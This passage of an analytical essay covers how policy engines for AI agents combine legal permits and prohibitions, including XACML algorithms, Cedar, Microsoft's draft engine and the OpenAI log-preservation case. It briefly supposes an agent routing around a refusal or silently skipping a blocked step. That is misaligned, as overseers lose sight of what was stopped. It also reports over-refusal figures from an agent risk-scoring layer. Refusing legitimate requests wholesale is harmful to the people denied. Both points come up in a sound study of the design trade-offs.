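In von Wright's logic, "may not" and "must refrain" are equivalent, so the third and fourth rows look identical. In a computer system, they differ in who applies the rule. The gateway enforces a prohibition of type A− and can stop the action whatever the agent does, whereas a duty to refrain is addressed to the agent, which might ignore it.

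Lupu and Sloman count the first row as a conflict, which is right for their purposes because an engine can't return both "permit" and "deny" for the same request. But the company can comply with both laws by doing nothing, as the reinsurers could in *Hartford*. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), which builds on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's account of conflicting norms, gives the example of one rule that prohibits people from leaving a building and another that permits them to leave. Anyone who stays inside obeys the first rule and doesn't violate the second.

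Refusing a permitted act is safe only if the lawmaker merely tolerates the act. Von Wright distinguishes this tolerance from two stronger kinds of permission. If the lawmaker also forbids others to hinder the act, the person has what he calls a right, and if it orders others to make the act possible, the person has a claim. When a company's engine handles a customer's permission, refusing a merely tolerated act only leaves the permission unused, but refusing may break the law if the customer has a claim. The GDPR's "right" to erasure is a claim in this sense, since the company must do the erasing. Encoding it as a mere permission because the text says "right" would misclassify the rule.

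Recognizing the conflict in the last row requires knowledge of the world, because the wording of two demands for an original document doesn't show that only one original exists. In Kelsen's variety of this, which he called a partial conflict, one rule requires payment in cash and another requires payment by card. Both rules still require payment, so a layer that blocked the payment altogether would breach the requirement they share.

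The other conflicts are easier to find. According to the Imperial College slide, software can detect potential ones from overlaps between the policies' actors, actions and objects alone. This depends on shared terms, so someone has to record that "preserving" a file means not "erasing" it. An overlap doesn't prove a conflict. In their 1997 paper, Lupu and Sloman say overlaps are unavoidable and often harmless, because one policy may take precedence over the other.

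### Differences in strictness

Many supposed conflicts between regimes are only differences in strictness. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to report a serious data breach to the authorities. If another regime allows only 24 hours, a company that reports to both authorities within 24 hours satisfies both regimes, so nobody has to decide which law prevails.

One way to test for this is to ask which courses of action each regime would accept, and whether any course is on both lists. For two regimes with sets of acceptable courses *S₁* and *S₂*, and a set *F* of things the company can actually do:

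*conflict = no course of action belongs to S₁, S₂ and F at once*

One regime may require a company to keep a record for at least five years and another for at least seven. Any period of seven years or more satisfies both, so the company keeps the record for seven. If the second regime instead requires deletion within four years, no period satisfies both. Two minimums can always be reconciled by meeting the longer one, at least in principle, but a minimum and a maximum may not be.

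The set *F* covers the case of the signed original, where each authority's demand is acceptable on its own but the facts make it impossible to meet both. *F* also depends on which tools the agent has. Suppose one law requires a company to send an auditor its transaction records and another forbids sending customers' names abroad. If the agent's only tool sends complete files, no available action satisfies both laws. A tool that removes the names first would add an action to *F* and might remove the conflict, even though the laws stay the same.

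One rule is stricter than another only if both restrict behavior in the same direction. Keeping records for longer is stricter to a tax inspector but laxer to a privacy regulator. A team that resolves every difference by choosing "the strictest rule" will therefore sometimes break the other law. This is most likely with deletion, where keeping everything looks cautious but may violate a privacy law.

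### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A real case closely resembles Request B, in which a German customer asks for her data to be deleted while a US court has ordered the group to keep it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations joined. The publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users, but OpenAI was deleting some of it because it normally removed chats from its systems within 30 days after users erased them.

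When the issue reached Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in January 2025, she at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world provided for deletion. Wang pressed the company on "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not", distinguishing a prohibition from a preference.

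By May, Judge Wang had no commitment from OpenAI to keep the data voluntarily. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, from then until further notice. The order applied whether the deletion was due to a user's request or to privacy laws that "might require OpenAI to do so". She had heard the objection about privacy laws and acknowledged the possible conflict in the order.

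OpenAI challenged the order and lost twice. Wang declined within days to reconsider or narrow it, according to a law firm's summary, Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

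According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded on 27 May. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their chats and so had none to delete or preserve.

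OpenAI put the retained chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. That reduces the harm to users, but it doesn't fulfil a duty to erase, since storing data is a form of processing under the GDPR. On its page, OpenAI asked whether the order violated the GDPR and answered that it was complying "because we must follow the law", which doesn't resolve the question because the GDPR is also law.

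The publishers and OpenAI ended the conflict by negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (9 October 2025) records their agreement that OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data had stopped on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

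The stipulation gives no reason for that exemption, but it covers the places where the GDPR or a close equivalent is in force. The match is only approximate, because the exemption depends on where the user's request originated and the GDPR's scope does not. The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep future logs from accounts linked to nearly ninety listed web domains, wherever the user is. Some of these domains are Spanish, so the same conflict may still arise for those accounts.

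For about four and a half months, OpenAI was legally required in the United States to keep chats that some European users had a right to have erased. No court decided which duty took priority. The dispute over evidence has continued. On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer for one of them called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). A company that chooses deletion in such a conflict can expect the same accusation.

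### Does the GDPR's own exception remove the conflict?

A deletion duty conflicts with a preservation duty only if the deletion duty applies. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) obliges a company to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the person may have withdrawn her consent, or the company may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for. But under Article 17(3) the duty does not apply "to the extent that processing is necessary" for certain purposes, two of which could matter in Request B.

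Article 17(3)(b) covers processing required by a legal obligation under "Union or Member State law", so an obligation imposed by a US court's order does not qualify. Article 17(3)(e) covers "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", without specifying whose claims or where the court sits.

There is a good textual argument that (e) includes American lawsuits. The drafters limited (b) to European law but did not limit (e), two lines later, in the same way. The GDPR also uses nearly the same phrase as (e) in its rules on sending data out of the EU, where a foreign lawsuit is the obvious case. But if every foreign preservation order qualified under (e), the limit in (b) would achieve very little, because a foreign authority could get around it through any lawsuit.

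The word "necessary" allows a compromise. Keeping a particular document because it is evidence in a particular case can be necessary for a legal claim, even if the case is in New York. It is much harder to argue that keeping millions of strangers' conversations is necessary. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang's order was meant to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. A sample of the chats might have been enough to find that out.

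Article 17(3) applies "to the extent" that keeping the data is necessary, so the customer's record in Request B has to be split up. The record might contain invoices, emails about a machine part involved in the US lawsuit, a newsletter profile, and notes from unrelated phone calls.

- *Invoices.* German commercial and tax law requires companies to keep them for years. That is member-state law, so (b) applies and there is no duty to delete them yet. The US order points the same way.
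- *Emails about the part.* They are evidence in the lawsuit. On the better reading (e) applies, the duty to delete falls away, and the subsidiary can keep them without breaching either law.
- *Newsletter profile.* If it couldn't serve as evidence of anything, the US order doesn't reach it. The subsidiary should delete it.
- *Call notes.* The order covers any record that *might* be evidence, and a cautious American lawyer would include the notes. A German regulator may well say that keeping them isn't necessary for any claim. Here the conflict is real.

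The exception removes most of the conflict, leaving only the records that the order covers and (e) doesn't. How many remain depends mainly on how broad the judge makes the order. In Request B, it may be a few pages of notes. In OpenAI's case, where the order covered every deleted log from the affected services, it was probably most of the European data.

For the call notes, the layer's decision on (e) should be "undetermined", because the meaning of the law is uncertain and no database lookup will settle it. The request should go to a lawyer. In the meantime, the notes should stay where they are, because the company can delete them later but can't restore them once they're deleted. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond to such a request, so a short wait isn't yet a breach. The lawyer may also be able to ask the US court to narrow the order, since OpenAI's lawyers eventually got one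 narrowed by agreement.

### What an engine with only permit and deny does with Request B

Most current policy engines have no means of expressing the customer's side of this. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that Cedar and Rego, another widely used policy language, have no construct for an obligation; their own system, AgenticRei, adds one. A company using Cedar therefore has to write the duty to delete as something else, and the obvious candidate is a permit:

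*permit deletion if the customer has asked for it*

*forbid deletion if a court has ordered the record kept*

When the agent proposes to delete the call notes, both rules match. The prohibition wins, the engine returns "deny", and the notes stay. That may be the right outcome for now, but the engine has treated the request as the first row of the table, a permit against a prohibition, where refusing complies with both rules. The GDPR duty to delete the notes still applies, and the company may be in breach of it. The log records the same decision as it would if someone had tried to delete the notes with no legal reason to do so.

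The permit also has no effect if nobody proposes the deletion. Suppose there is no court order and the customer asks for erasure, but the agent never attempts it. The company breaks the law by failing to act, yet the engine returns no decision because it runs only when a tool call arrives.

An obligation to do something is equivalent to a prohibition on not doing it, so the duty could be written as "forbid *keeping* the record after the customer has asked for deletion". The software would never apply this rule, however, because keeping a record isn't a tool call. The company could create such a call and have a nightly program use it to check with the engine whether each overdue record may be kept. For the call notes, the engine would then deny the keeping at night and deny the deletion in the morning. Each answer would be correct under the rule that produced it. Detecting that the company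 had no lawful option left would require a program outside the engine that treats keeping and deleting as the only alternatives.

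## How several decisions are combined into one

Cedar blocked the deletion of the call notes in Request B because its combining algorithm lets one prohibition override any number of permits. Other engines use other algorithms. Given the same matching permit and prohibition, one algorithm allows the deletion, another blocks it, and a third returns no usable decision.

XACML 3.0 (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, has the fullest catalogue of these algorithms. The standard is much older than AI agents, but people still use its vocabulary. For example, Microsoft describes deny-overrides in its draft agent engine as aligned with XACML's version.

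### The standard algorithms

An XACML policy set is a tree of policies and other policy sets, and each policy contains rules. Each rule, policy, or set can have a target, which tests whether it applies to the request. Each policy and set specifies the algorithm for combining its contents, so a company could write one policy per regime, put them all in one set, and use one algorithm to combine the rules within each policy and another to combine the policies.

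*The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) gives the example of a hospital with one policy for patient records and another for medical records. Within each policy, a deny overrides a permit, but the policy set containing them permits a request if either policy does. In an emergency, a doctor asks to read the record of a patient who isn't his. The engine permits this because one rule lets all doctors read patient records. He then tries to add the treatment to the patient's medical record. One rule lets doctors write medical records for their own patients, and another forbids them to write anyone else's. Neither policy permits the entry, so the engine refuses it.

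XACML 3.0 has six main algorithms:

- *Deny-overrides*: if any decision is deny, the result is deny. Otherwise a permit wins.
- *Permit-overrides*: if any decision is permit, the result is permit. Otherwise a deny wins.
- *First-applicable*: the engine works down the list and stops at the first decision other than "not applicable".
- *Only-one-applicable*: if exactly one policy's target matches, the result is that policy's decision. If two or more match, the result is undetermined, even when they agree.
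- *Deny-unless-permit*: if any decision is permit, the result is permit. Everything else becomes deny.
- *Permit-unless-deny*: if any decision is deny, the result is deny. Everything else becomes permit.

The names of the last two are misleading. Under deny-unless-permit, a single permit overrides any number of denies, though the name sounds like the strict option. Permit-unless-deny gives prohibitions priority, but it permits anything that no rule addresses.

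XACML's deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny algorithms always return a definite permit or deny. The gateway needs a definite answer in the end, so OASIS recommends them mainly for the top of the policy tree. Lower down, they can produce wrong decisions. Suppose a company writes separate policies for the GDPR, US sanctions and HIPAA, ends each with a default deny, and combines the three with deny-overrides. An invoice for machine parts matches nothing in the HIPAA policy, so that policy returns its default deny. This overrides the permits from the other two policies, and the company can't pay the invoice or any other that the HIPAA policy doesn't cover. Each regime's policy has to be able to return "not applicable", and default deny should apply only once, at the top.

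### Combining undetermined decisions

When a missing fact leaves a rule undetermined, XACML 3.0 also records what the rule could have returned. A prohibition with a missing fact might have produced a deny, but never a permit. This gives three kinds of undetermined decision:

- *U(D)*: could have been deny, but not permit
- *U(P)*: could have been permit, but not deny
- *U(DP)*: could have been either

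With P for permit, D for deny and N for not applicable, deny-overrides combines two decisions as follows.

| | P | D | N | U(P) | U(D) | U(DP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | P | D | P | P | U(DP) | U(DP) |
| **D** | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **N** | P | D | N | U(P) | U(D) | U(DP) |
| **U(P)** | P | D | U(P) | U(P) | U(DP) | U(DP) |
| **U(D)** | U(DP) | D | U(D) | U(DP) | U(D) | U(DP) |
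| **U(DP)** | U(DP) | D | U(DP) | U(DP) | U(DP) | U(DP) |

A permit combined with U(P) is still a permit, because neither rule could prohibit the action, whatever the missing fact turns out to be. A permit combined with U(D) becomes U(DP), because the missing fact could change the result to a deny.

Ramli and colleagues show that the whole table follows from one ranking. "Not applicable" is at the bottom, with two branches above it. One has U(P) with permit above it, and the other has only U(D). U(DP) is above both branches, and deny is above U(DP) at the top. The combined decision is the lowest one that ranks at or above both inputs. For permit-overrides, the ranking is the same with permit and deny swapped.

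The other algorithms treat missing facts differently. In the next table, the order of each pair matters only for first-applicable, and a plain U means the algorithm doesn't track the three kinds.

| Decisions, in order | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D | D | P | P | U | P | D |
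| D, P | D | P | D | U | P | D |
| P, P | P | P | P | U | P | P |
| N, N | N | N | N | N | D | P |
| U(P), P | P | P | U | U | P | P |
| P, U(D) | U(DP) | P | P | U | P | P |
| D, U(P) | D | U(DP) | D | U | D | D |
| U(D), N | U(D) | U(D) | U | U | D | P |

In the fifth row, first-applicable stops at the undetermined permit, although the next rule would permit the action anyway. In the last row, permit-unless-deny allows a request even though the engine couldn't evaluate the only relevant prohibition.

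Under the OASIS standard, the engine reduces the three kinds of undetermined decision to a plain "Indeterminate" at the top of the tree, although it may also name the missing field. By default, a target that tests a missing field doesn't match, much as in Microsoft's draft, and XACML treats the rule as "not applicable" rather than undetermined. To get an undetermined decision, the person writing the rule has to mark the field as one that must be present. If nobody does that for the destination country in Request A, the three kinds of undetermined decision give no protection.

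### Order, grouping and monotonicity

A company's rules change constantly as people add regimes, move policies to other departments' files, or leave out fields. Three mathematical properties describe which of these changes can accidentally alter a decision.

An algorithm is *order-independent* if rearranging its inputs never changes the result. First-applicable is order-dependent. In the first two rows above, a permit followed by a deny gives permit, and the reverse order gives deny. A regime's position in the file therefore determines its priority, even if nobody intended that.

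An algorithm is *associative* if combining *a* and *b* first and then adding *c* gives the same result as starting with *b* and *c*. This matters when a company groups its policies by country or department. Only-one-applicable is not associative, because grouping can change how many items count as applicable. Suppose three policies are in one list and only the third applies, with a permit, so the result is permit. If someone moves the first two into a folder that has no target of its own, the folder counts as applicable to every request, even when nothing inside it applies. Two items now apply, so the result is undetermined.

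An older version of deny-overrides, which XACML keeps for compatibility, has a similar defect. Suppose two rules permit a payment, but the engine can't evaluate one of them. If both rules are in the same policy, the working rule prevails and the result is permit. If each rule has its own policy, the policy with the broken rule returns "undetermined", the older algorithm converts that to a deny, and the payment fails. The current version avoids this because U(P) shows that the broken rule could not have produced a deny.

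The third property is *monotonicity*. Deny ranks below "not applicable", which ranks below permit. An algorithm is monotone if raising one input in this ranking never turns a permit into something else. Only-one-applicable also lacks this property. If data-protection law permits sending an invoice and tax law doesn't address it, the result is permit. If tax law later permits it as well, the result becomes undetermined.

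A related form of monotonicity applies to facts rather than decisions. Removing information from a request should never turn a denial into a permit. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, a language for access policies, show how a user can exploit a system that lacks this property. In their example, a company lets its staff read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor. A request that lists both employers is denied. If the user leaves out the competitor, the prohibition no longer matches and the engine allows access. They call this an attribute-hiding attack and believe they were the first to identify it.

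An AI agent can hide an attribute by mistake, without any attacker, if it labels a file "contact details" when the file also contains health data. Marking the field as required won't catch this, because that only catches a field that is missing entirely. It is safer to take the labels from the company's own records than from the tool call.

PTaCL has a stricter "and" than Kleene's for missing fields. Under Kleene's rules, one false condition makes the whole test false, but in PTaCL a missing mandatory field makes the whole test undetermined, whatever the other conditions are. This prevents a requester from hiding a missing field by making another condition false. A permission layer could reasonably use Kleene's version for facts it looks up itself and PTaCL's for fields the agent fills in.

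The next table covers the current XACML algorithms and assumes that the rules' authors have marked every field as required.

| Algorithm | Order-independent | Associative | Monotone in decisions | A missing field never turns a refusal into a permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permit-overrides | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First-applicable | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
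| Only-one-applicable | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
| Deny-unless-permit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permit-unless-deny | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

Permit-overrides has all four properties but would still allow the payment in Request C, so having all four doesn't make an algorithm a good choice.

Under deny-overrides, the order in which rules are evaluated doesn't affect the decision, but it can affect the instructions that come with it. In XACML, a rule can attach an instruction for the gateway to its decision, such as "deny, and notify the data-protection officer". These instructions are called obligations, but they are narrower than legal duties because they take effect only alongside a matching decision. If two regimes prohibit the same transfer and each attaches a notice to a different official, the engine can stop at the first deny it finds, so only one official may be notified.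 OASIS acknowledges that the set of instructions "is not deterministic" and offers an ordered version of the algorithm. This version makes the outcome repeatable, but the engine still stops at the first deny and can drop the second notice.

### Algebras of policies

Several researchers have tried to replace such lists of algorithms with a few basic operations. In 2002 Piero Bonatti, Sabrina De Capitani di Vimercati and Pierangela Samarati published an algebra that treats a policy as the set of actions it permits, so policies can be combined with ordinary set operations. If one policy permits sending invoices and reading files, and another permits reading files and deleting notes, their union permits all three actions and their intersection permits only reading files.

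The algebra also has an operation that replaces one policy with another within a stated area *S*:

*(P₁ − S) ∪ (P₂ ∩ S)*

This suits a corporate group whose German subsidiary has its own rules. The group policy *P₁* applies outside *S*, and the German policy *P₂* applies inside it.

A set of permitted actions can't distinguish a prohibited action from one the policy doesn't address, because both are simply outside the set. Intersecting the GDPR with HIPAA in this way would therefore block the machine-parts invoice, as the misplaced default deny did. Other algebras give each policy two sets, *P* for what it permits and *D* for what it prohibits. Deny-overrides, followed by a default deny, is then one line:

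*allowed = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …)*

The order and grouping of a union don't matter, so they don't matter here either.

Glenn Bruns and Michael Huth took a different route in PBel, a policy language they described in 2011. They used the four values of a logic that Nuel Belnap had designed for incomplete and contradictory information. In access control these become *neither*, *permit*, *deny* and *both*. "Neither" corresponds to "not applicable", and "both" records that one policy permitted the action and another prohibited it. The basic way to combine two policies is to pool what they return:

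| | neither | permit | deny | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **neither** | neither | permit | deny | both |
| **permit** | permit | permit | both | both |
| **deny** | deny | both | deny | both |
| **both** | both | both | both | both |

This separates collecting the decisions from settling them. A second operation replaces one value with another. Replacing "both" with deny gives deny-overrides, replacing "both" with permit gives permit-overrides, and replacing "neither" with deny adds a default deny. A layer could also stop before the replacement and send every "both" to a lawyer. (How to report such conflicts is the subject of a later section.)

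Only-one-applicable takes a little more work. With ⊕ for pooling, ⊗ for keeping only what two values have in common, and ¬ for swapping permit and deny, Bruns and Huth's formula is:

*(p ⊕ q) ⊕ ((p ⊕ ¬p) ⊗ (q ⊕ ¬q))*

Pooling a policy's answer with its opposite gives "both" if the policy has any answer and "neither" if it has none. The second half is therefore "both" only when *p* and *q* each have an answer, and the whole result is then "both" regardless of the first half. As a result, two permits give the same result as a permit and a denial.

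The four values have no place for missing information about a rule that might apply. According to Ramli and colleagues, Bruns and Huth suggested treating undetermined decisions as "both", which gives wrong results. Suppose one rule permits a payment, and the engine can't evaluate a second rule that could only have permitted it too. Under XACML's deny-overrides the result is permit. If the engine records the second decision as "both", pooling gives "both", the replacement turns that into deny, and two rules that could only permit have produced a refusal. (Ramli and colleagues present their own example under the name permit-overrides, but the formula they print replaces "both" with deny, which makes it deny-overrides.)

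A permission layer that handles several regimes needs to distinguish "undetermined" from "both", because they call for different responses. An "undetermined" result often means somebody should look up a fact. More facts may not resolve a "both" result, which means the rules give opposite answers.

An algebra's operations may also be too weak to express the policy a company wants. Crampton and Williams (2017), in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, call a language functionally complete if its operations can reproduce any table of inputs and results. PTaCL and PBel are functionally complete, but XACML is not. A company that can't build its table from XACML's algorithms has to either approximate it, which may produce unintended decisions, or write a custom algorithm. Custom algorithms tend to accumulate, because adding one doesn't guarantee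 that the language can express the next table.

PTaCL needs only three operations, but the formulas quickly become hard to read. Let deny be 0, "not applicable" ½ and permit 1, and let *x′* be *x* with ½ replaced by 0. In these terms, the formula that Crampton and Williams give for permit-overrides is:

*permit-overrides(a, b) = min( max(a, b′), max(a′, b) )*

For a permit and a "not applicable", *a* = 1 and *b* = ½. Both maximums are 1, so the result is permit. For deny-overrides, the author has to swap permit and deny in the inputs, apply the same formula, and swap them back, which makes the rule harder for compliance lawyers to check.

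Crampton and Williams therefore ask for a stronger property, canonical completeness, which means that a routine method can turn any table into a policy in a standard form. They prove that PBel lacks this property and construct a four-valued version of PTaCL that has it. This would be useful for legal rules, because a lawyer could review a table of sixteen cells and software could write the formula.

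### How Cedar combines decisions

Cedar has only one combining algorithm. It has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid, and evaluates every request in the same way:

1. If any forbid rule matches, the decision is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, the decision is allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is deny.

This is the set formula for *allowed* given earlier. Rules have no priority numbers, and their order and grouping have no effect. Cedar's developers used Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, to prove these properties for a formal model of Cedar. Two departments can therefore edit their rules independently without accidentally cancelling each other's prohibitions.

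Cedar differs from XACML in how it treats errors. Cedar skips a rule that reads a missing field, so a permit combined with U(D) gives allow. A company using XACML could put deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit. The inner step would then return U(DP), which the outer step would turn into a refusal. To get the same result in Cedar, the rule's author has to test whether the field exists and forbid the action if it doesn't.

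### How Microsoft's draft combines decisions

Microsoft requires every implementation of its draft to support four strategies for competing decisions:

- *Deny-overrides* and *allow-overrides* work broadly as in XACML.
- *Most-specific-wins* prefers the rule with the narrowest scope, so a rule for one agent beats a company-wide one.
- *Priority-first-match*, the default, prefers the rule with the highest priority number, whether it allows or denies.

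Letting the most specific rule override the others ("most-specific-wins") is risky for legal rules. An "allow" rule written for an invoice agent would override a company-wide sanctions prohibition, even though sanctions law has no exception for invoice agents.

By default, the engine sorts the rules by priority and stops at the first match. This works like first-applicable, except that the order comes from numbers instead of positions. Every rule has priority 0 unless its author sets another number, and the draft has no tie-break. If a permit and a prohibition both have priority 0, the result may depend on how the software sorts equal items. Microsoft plans implementations in five programming languages, and their standard sorting functions don't all keep tied items in their original order.

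The draft protects a prohibition in a parent folder's policy from being overridden by policies in subfolders. In its example, the company forbids deletion with priority 200, and a development team adds a rule of the same name that allows it with priority 300. The engine discards the team's rule. But this protection depends on the rules having the same name. If the team gives its rule a different name, the engine adds it as a new rule, sorts it above the prohibition, and allows the deletion. Under another clause, "a deny from any source blocks the action". That would block the deletion, but the matching procedure doesn't implement the clause. A team can also set its folder not to inherit any parent policies, and the company's prohibitions then don't apply there.

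The draft also lets a company connect outside engines, including Cedar, but its own engine calls them only if no local rule matches. Suppose the legal department maintains the sanctions prohibitions in Cedar, and a developer adds a local rule that allows the payment tool. That rule matches every payment, so the engine never calls Cedar and allows the payment to the supplier in Request C, even though neither the legal department nor the developer has made an obvious mistake. Deny-overrides wouldn't help, because it can only resolve decisions that the engine has collected. A safer design would have the gateway call Cedar directly and require approval from both engines.

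Under the draft, the local engine skips any outside engine that returns an error and tries the next. If all of them fail, the default action applies, which is normally "allow". But the draft's fail-closed clause requires a denial for "errors communicating with external backends". The two clauses may be compatible if the first covers errors that an outside engine reports and the second covers unhandled exceptions. The payment would then go through if the sanctions engine reported an error, but would be blocked if that engine crashed.

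The draft also has no "undetermined" decision. A rule can allow, allow with a log entry, or deny ("block" means the same as "deny"). One setting requires human approval, but the default check on tool calls responds to it by denying the call, so the company has to build the escalation itself.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, a draft successor to XACML 3.0 published on 18 February 2026, keeps deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first-applicable and the two "unless" forms. It drops the older versions, including the one that turned an undetermined permit into a deny. It also drops only-one-applicable, which has poor mathematical properties but was the only standard algorithm that did not choose between policies when two applied. Companies can still define their own algorithms under the draft.

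### The four requests under each algorithm

To run Requests A to D through these algorithms, the company has to write each legal provision as a permit or a prohibition. None of the algorithms accepts a duty to act as an input, so the company writes each duty as a permit, marked here with an asterisk.

- *Request A, sending the customer's file to the US.* The discovery order requires it (P\*). The GDPR's transfer rules prohibit it (D), leaving aside their exceptions.
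- *Request B, deleting the call notes.* The US preservation order prohibits it (D). The GDPR requires it unless the exception for legal claims applies. A lawyer has yet to fill in that field, so the decision is U(P)\*.
- *Request C, paying the Chinese supplier.* US sanctions prohibit it (D). The Chinese order forbids refusing because of the sanctions (P\*).
- *Request D, telling the customer why the payment is late.* Payment law and the GDPR both give her a right to information (P\*, P\*). Anti-money-laundering law prohibits any reply that reveals the report. The reply is free text, and nobody has recorded whether it does, so the decision is U(D).

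For first-applicable, we assume the company lists its American rules first, then the European ones, starting with those on money laundering, and the Chinese ones last. In the results, D\* marks a refusal that may leave a duty unperformed without any record of it.

| Request | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny | Cedar |
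|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D\* | P | P | U | P | D\* | D\* |
| B | D\* | U | D\* | U | D\* | D\* | D\* |
| C | D\* | P | D\* | U | P | D\* | D\* |
| D | U | P | U | U | P | P | P |

The table has no column for Microsoft's default because its results in Requests A and C depend on the priority numbers. The numbers don't matter in Requests B and D, because a condition on a missing field is false. Only the prohibition matches in Request B, so the engine refuses the deletion, and only the permits match in Request D, so it sends the reply.

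Requests A and C have the same results in every column except first-applicable. Each consists of one permit and one deny, and an order-independent algorithm uses only those decisions, so it treats a court order to produce evidence the same as a Chinese order against complying with sanctions. If the company's lawyers think it should send the file but withhold the payment, they need a priority rule that takes account of where each decision came from. First-applicable gives those answers here only because the American rules are first in the list. With the Chinese and European rules first, it would withhold the file and make the payment.

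Request D has the most worrying results, because permit-overrides, both "unless" forms and Cedar all send the reply, and the company may commit a crime by tipping off the customer. Deny-overrides catches the problem, but only if someone has marked the missing field as required. Otherwise the prohibition counts as "not applicable", and every algorithm except only-one-applicable sends the reply.

Where the table shows D\*, a company using XACML could attach an instruction to the decision so that someone deals with the duty. XACML discards the instructions of any rule whose decision doesn't prevail, so in Request B an instruction attached to the GDPR's permit never reaches the gateway. The company should instead attach "open a case with the legal department" to the preservation order's prohibition. The gateway will then receive it, unless another prohibition also matches and the engine happens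 to reach that one first.

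## The case for letting any prohibition win, and its costs

The appeal of deny-overrides, Cedar's only combining algorithm, is practical. A lawyer who adds a prohibition knows it will hold whatever anyone else has written, and nobody has to rank one country's law above another's. As a way of combining laws, it rests on four premises:

1. A wrong permit does more lasting harm than a wrong refusal.
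2. Refusing is always lawful.
3. The prohibitions are correctly encoded.
4. Someone can lift a wrong refusal.

If all four premises are true, deny-overrides causes a company little harm beyond some delay. The premise that refusing is always lawful is false whenever a law requires action, which the next section covers. The other three are each partly true.

### Which mistake does more harm

Jerome Saltzer, who worked on the early time-sharing system Multics, gave the classic argument for preferring refusals in 1974. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to make it refuse access, which he called "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let people in, and few people complain about access they shouldn't have. Saltzer was defending default deny, but his reasoning also supports deny-overrides.

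The case for letting any prohibition win depends on somebody noticing the refusal. In 1974 that was a user at a terminal who wanted a file and would complain. An agent that gets an error message may look for another route, or skip the step and finish the rest of the task. If the skipped step was a refund, the customer may never learn that a rule stopped it.

On lasting harm, Requests A and B support the premise. The subsidiary can't take back the German customer's file once the parent's lawyers have it, and it can't restore deleted call notes. A refusal usually lets the company act later, but that helps only if acting later is still useful. For example, access on Monday doesn't help a doctor who needs to open an allergy record at three in the morning.

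A little decision theory shows when refusing is the better choice. Let *q* be the probability that the law really prohibits the action, *H* the harm of a wrong permit and *R* the harm of a wrong refusal. Refusing does less expected harm when

*q × H > (1 − q) × R*

If a wrong permit is twenty times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the company should refuse whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%. *q* measures doubt about whether the law prohibits the action, so this threshold doesn't justify breaking laws that carry small fines. Deny-overrides uses neither *q* nor the relative harms, so it treats a possible sanctions breach the same way as a newsletter sent an hour too early, even if the newsletter rule is usually wrong.

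*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measures the trade-off between allowing attacks and denying legitimate requests. The layer it tests gives each request a risk score and denies those above a threshold. The strictest threshold prevented 99.91% of attacks but denied 89.91% of legitimate requests. The loosest prevented 73.65% of attacks and denied 3.60% of legitimate requests. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60, both intermediate settings, stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests.

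A successful attack normally does more harm than a refused invoice, but the stricter setting's overall effect also depends on how common attacks are. The percentages imply that the test contained about twice as many attacks as legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand at an ordinary company were an attack, then out of a million requests the stricter setting would stop about 84 more attacks and refuse about 139,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 1,650 for each additional attack stopped. A stricter layer can therefore do more harm overall, even though a wrong permit can be far worse than a wrong refusal.

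### How small errors add up

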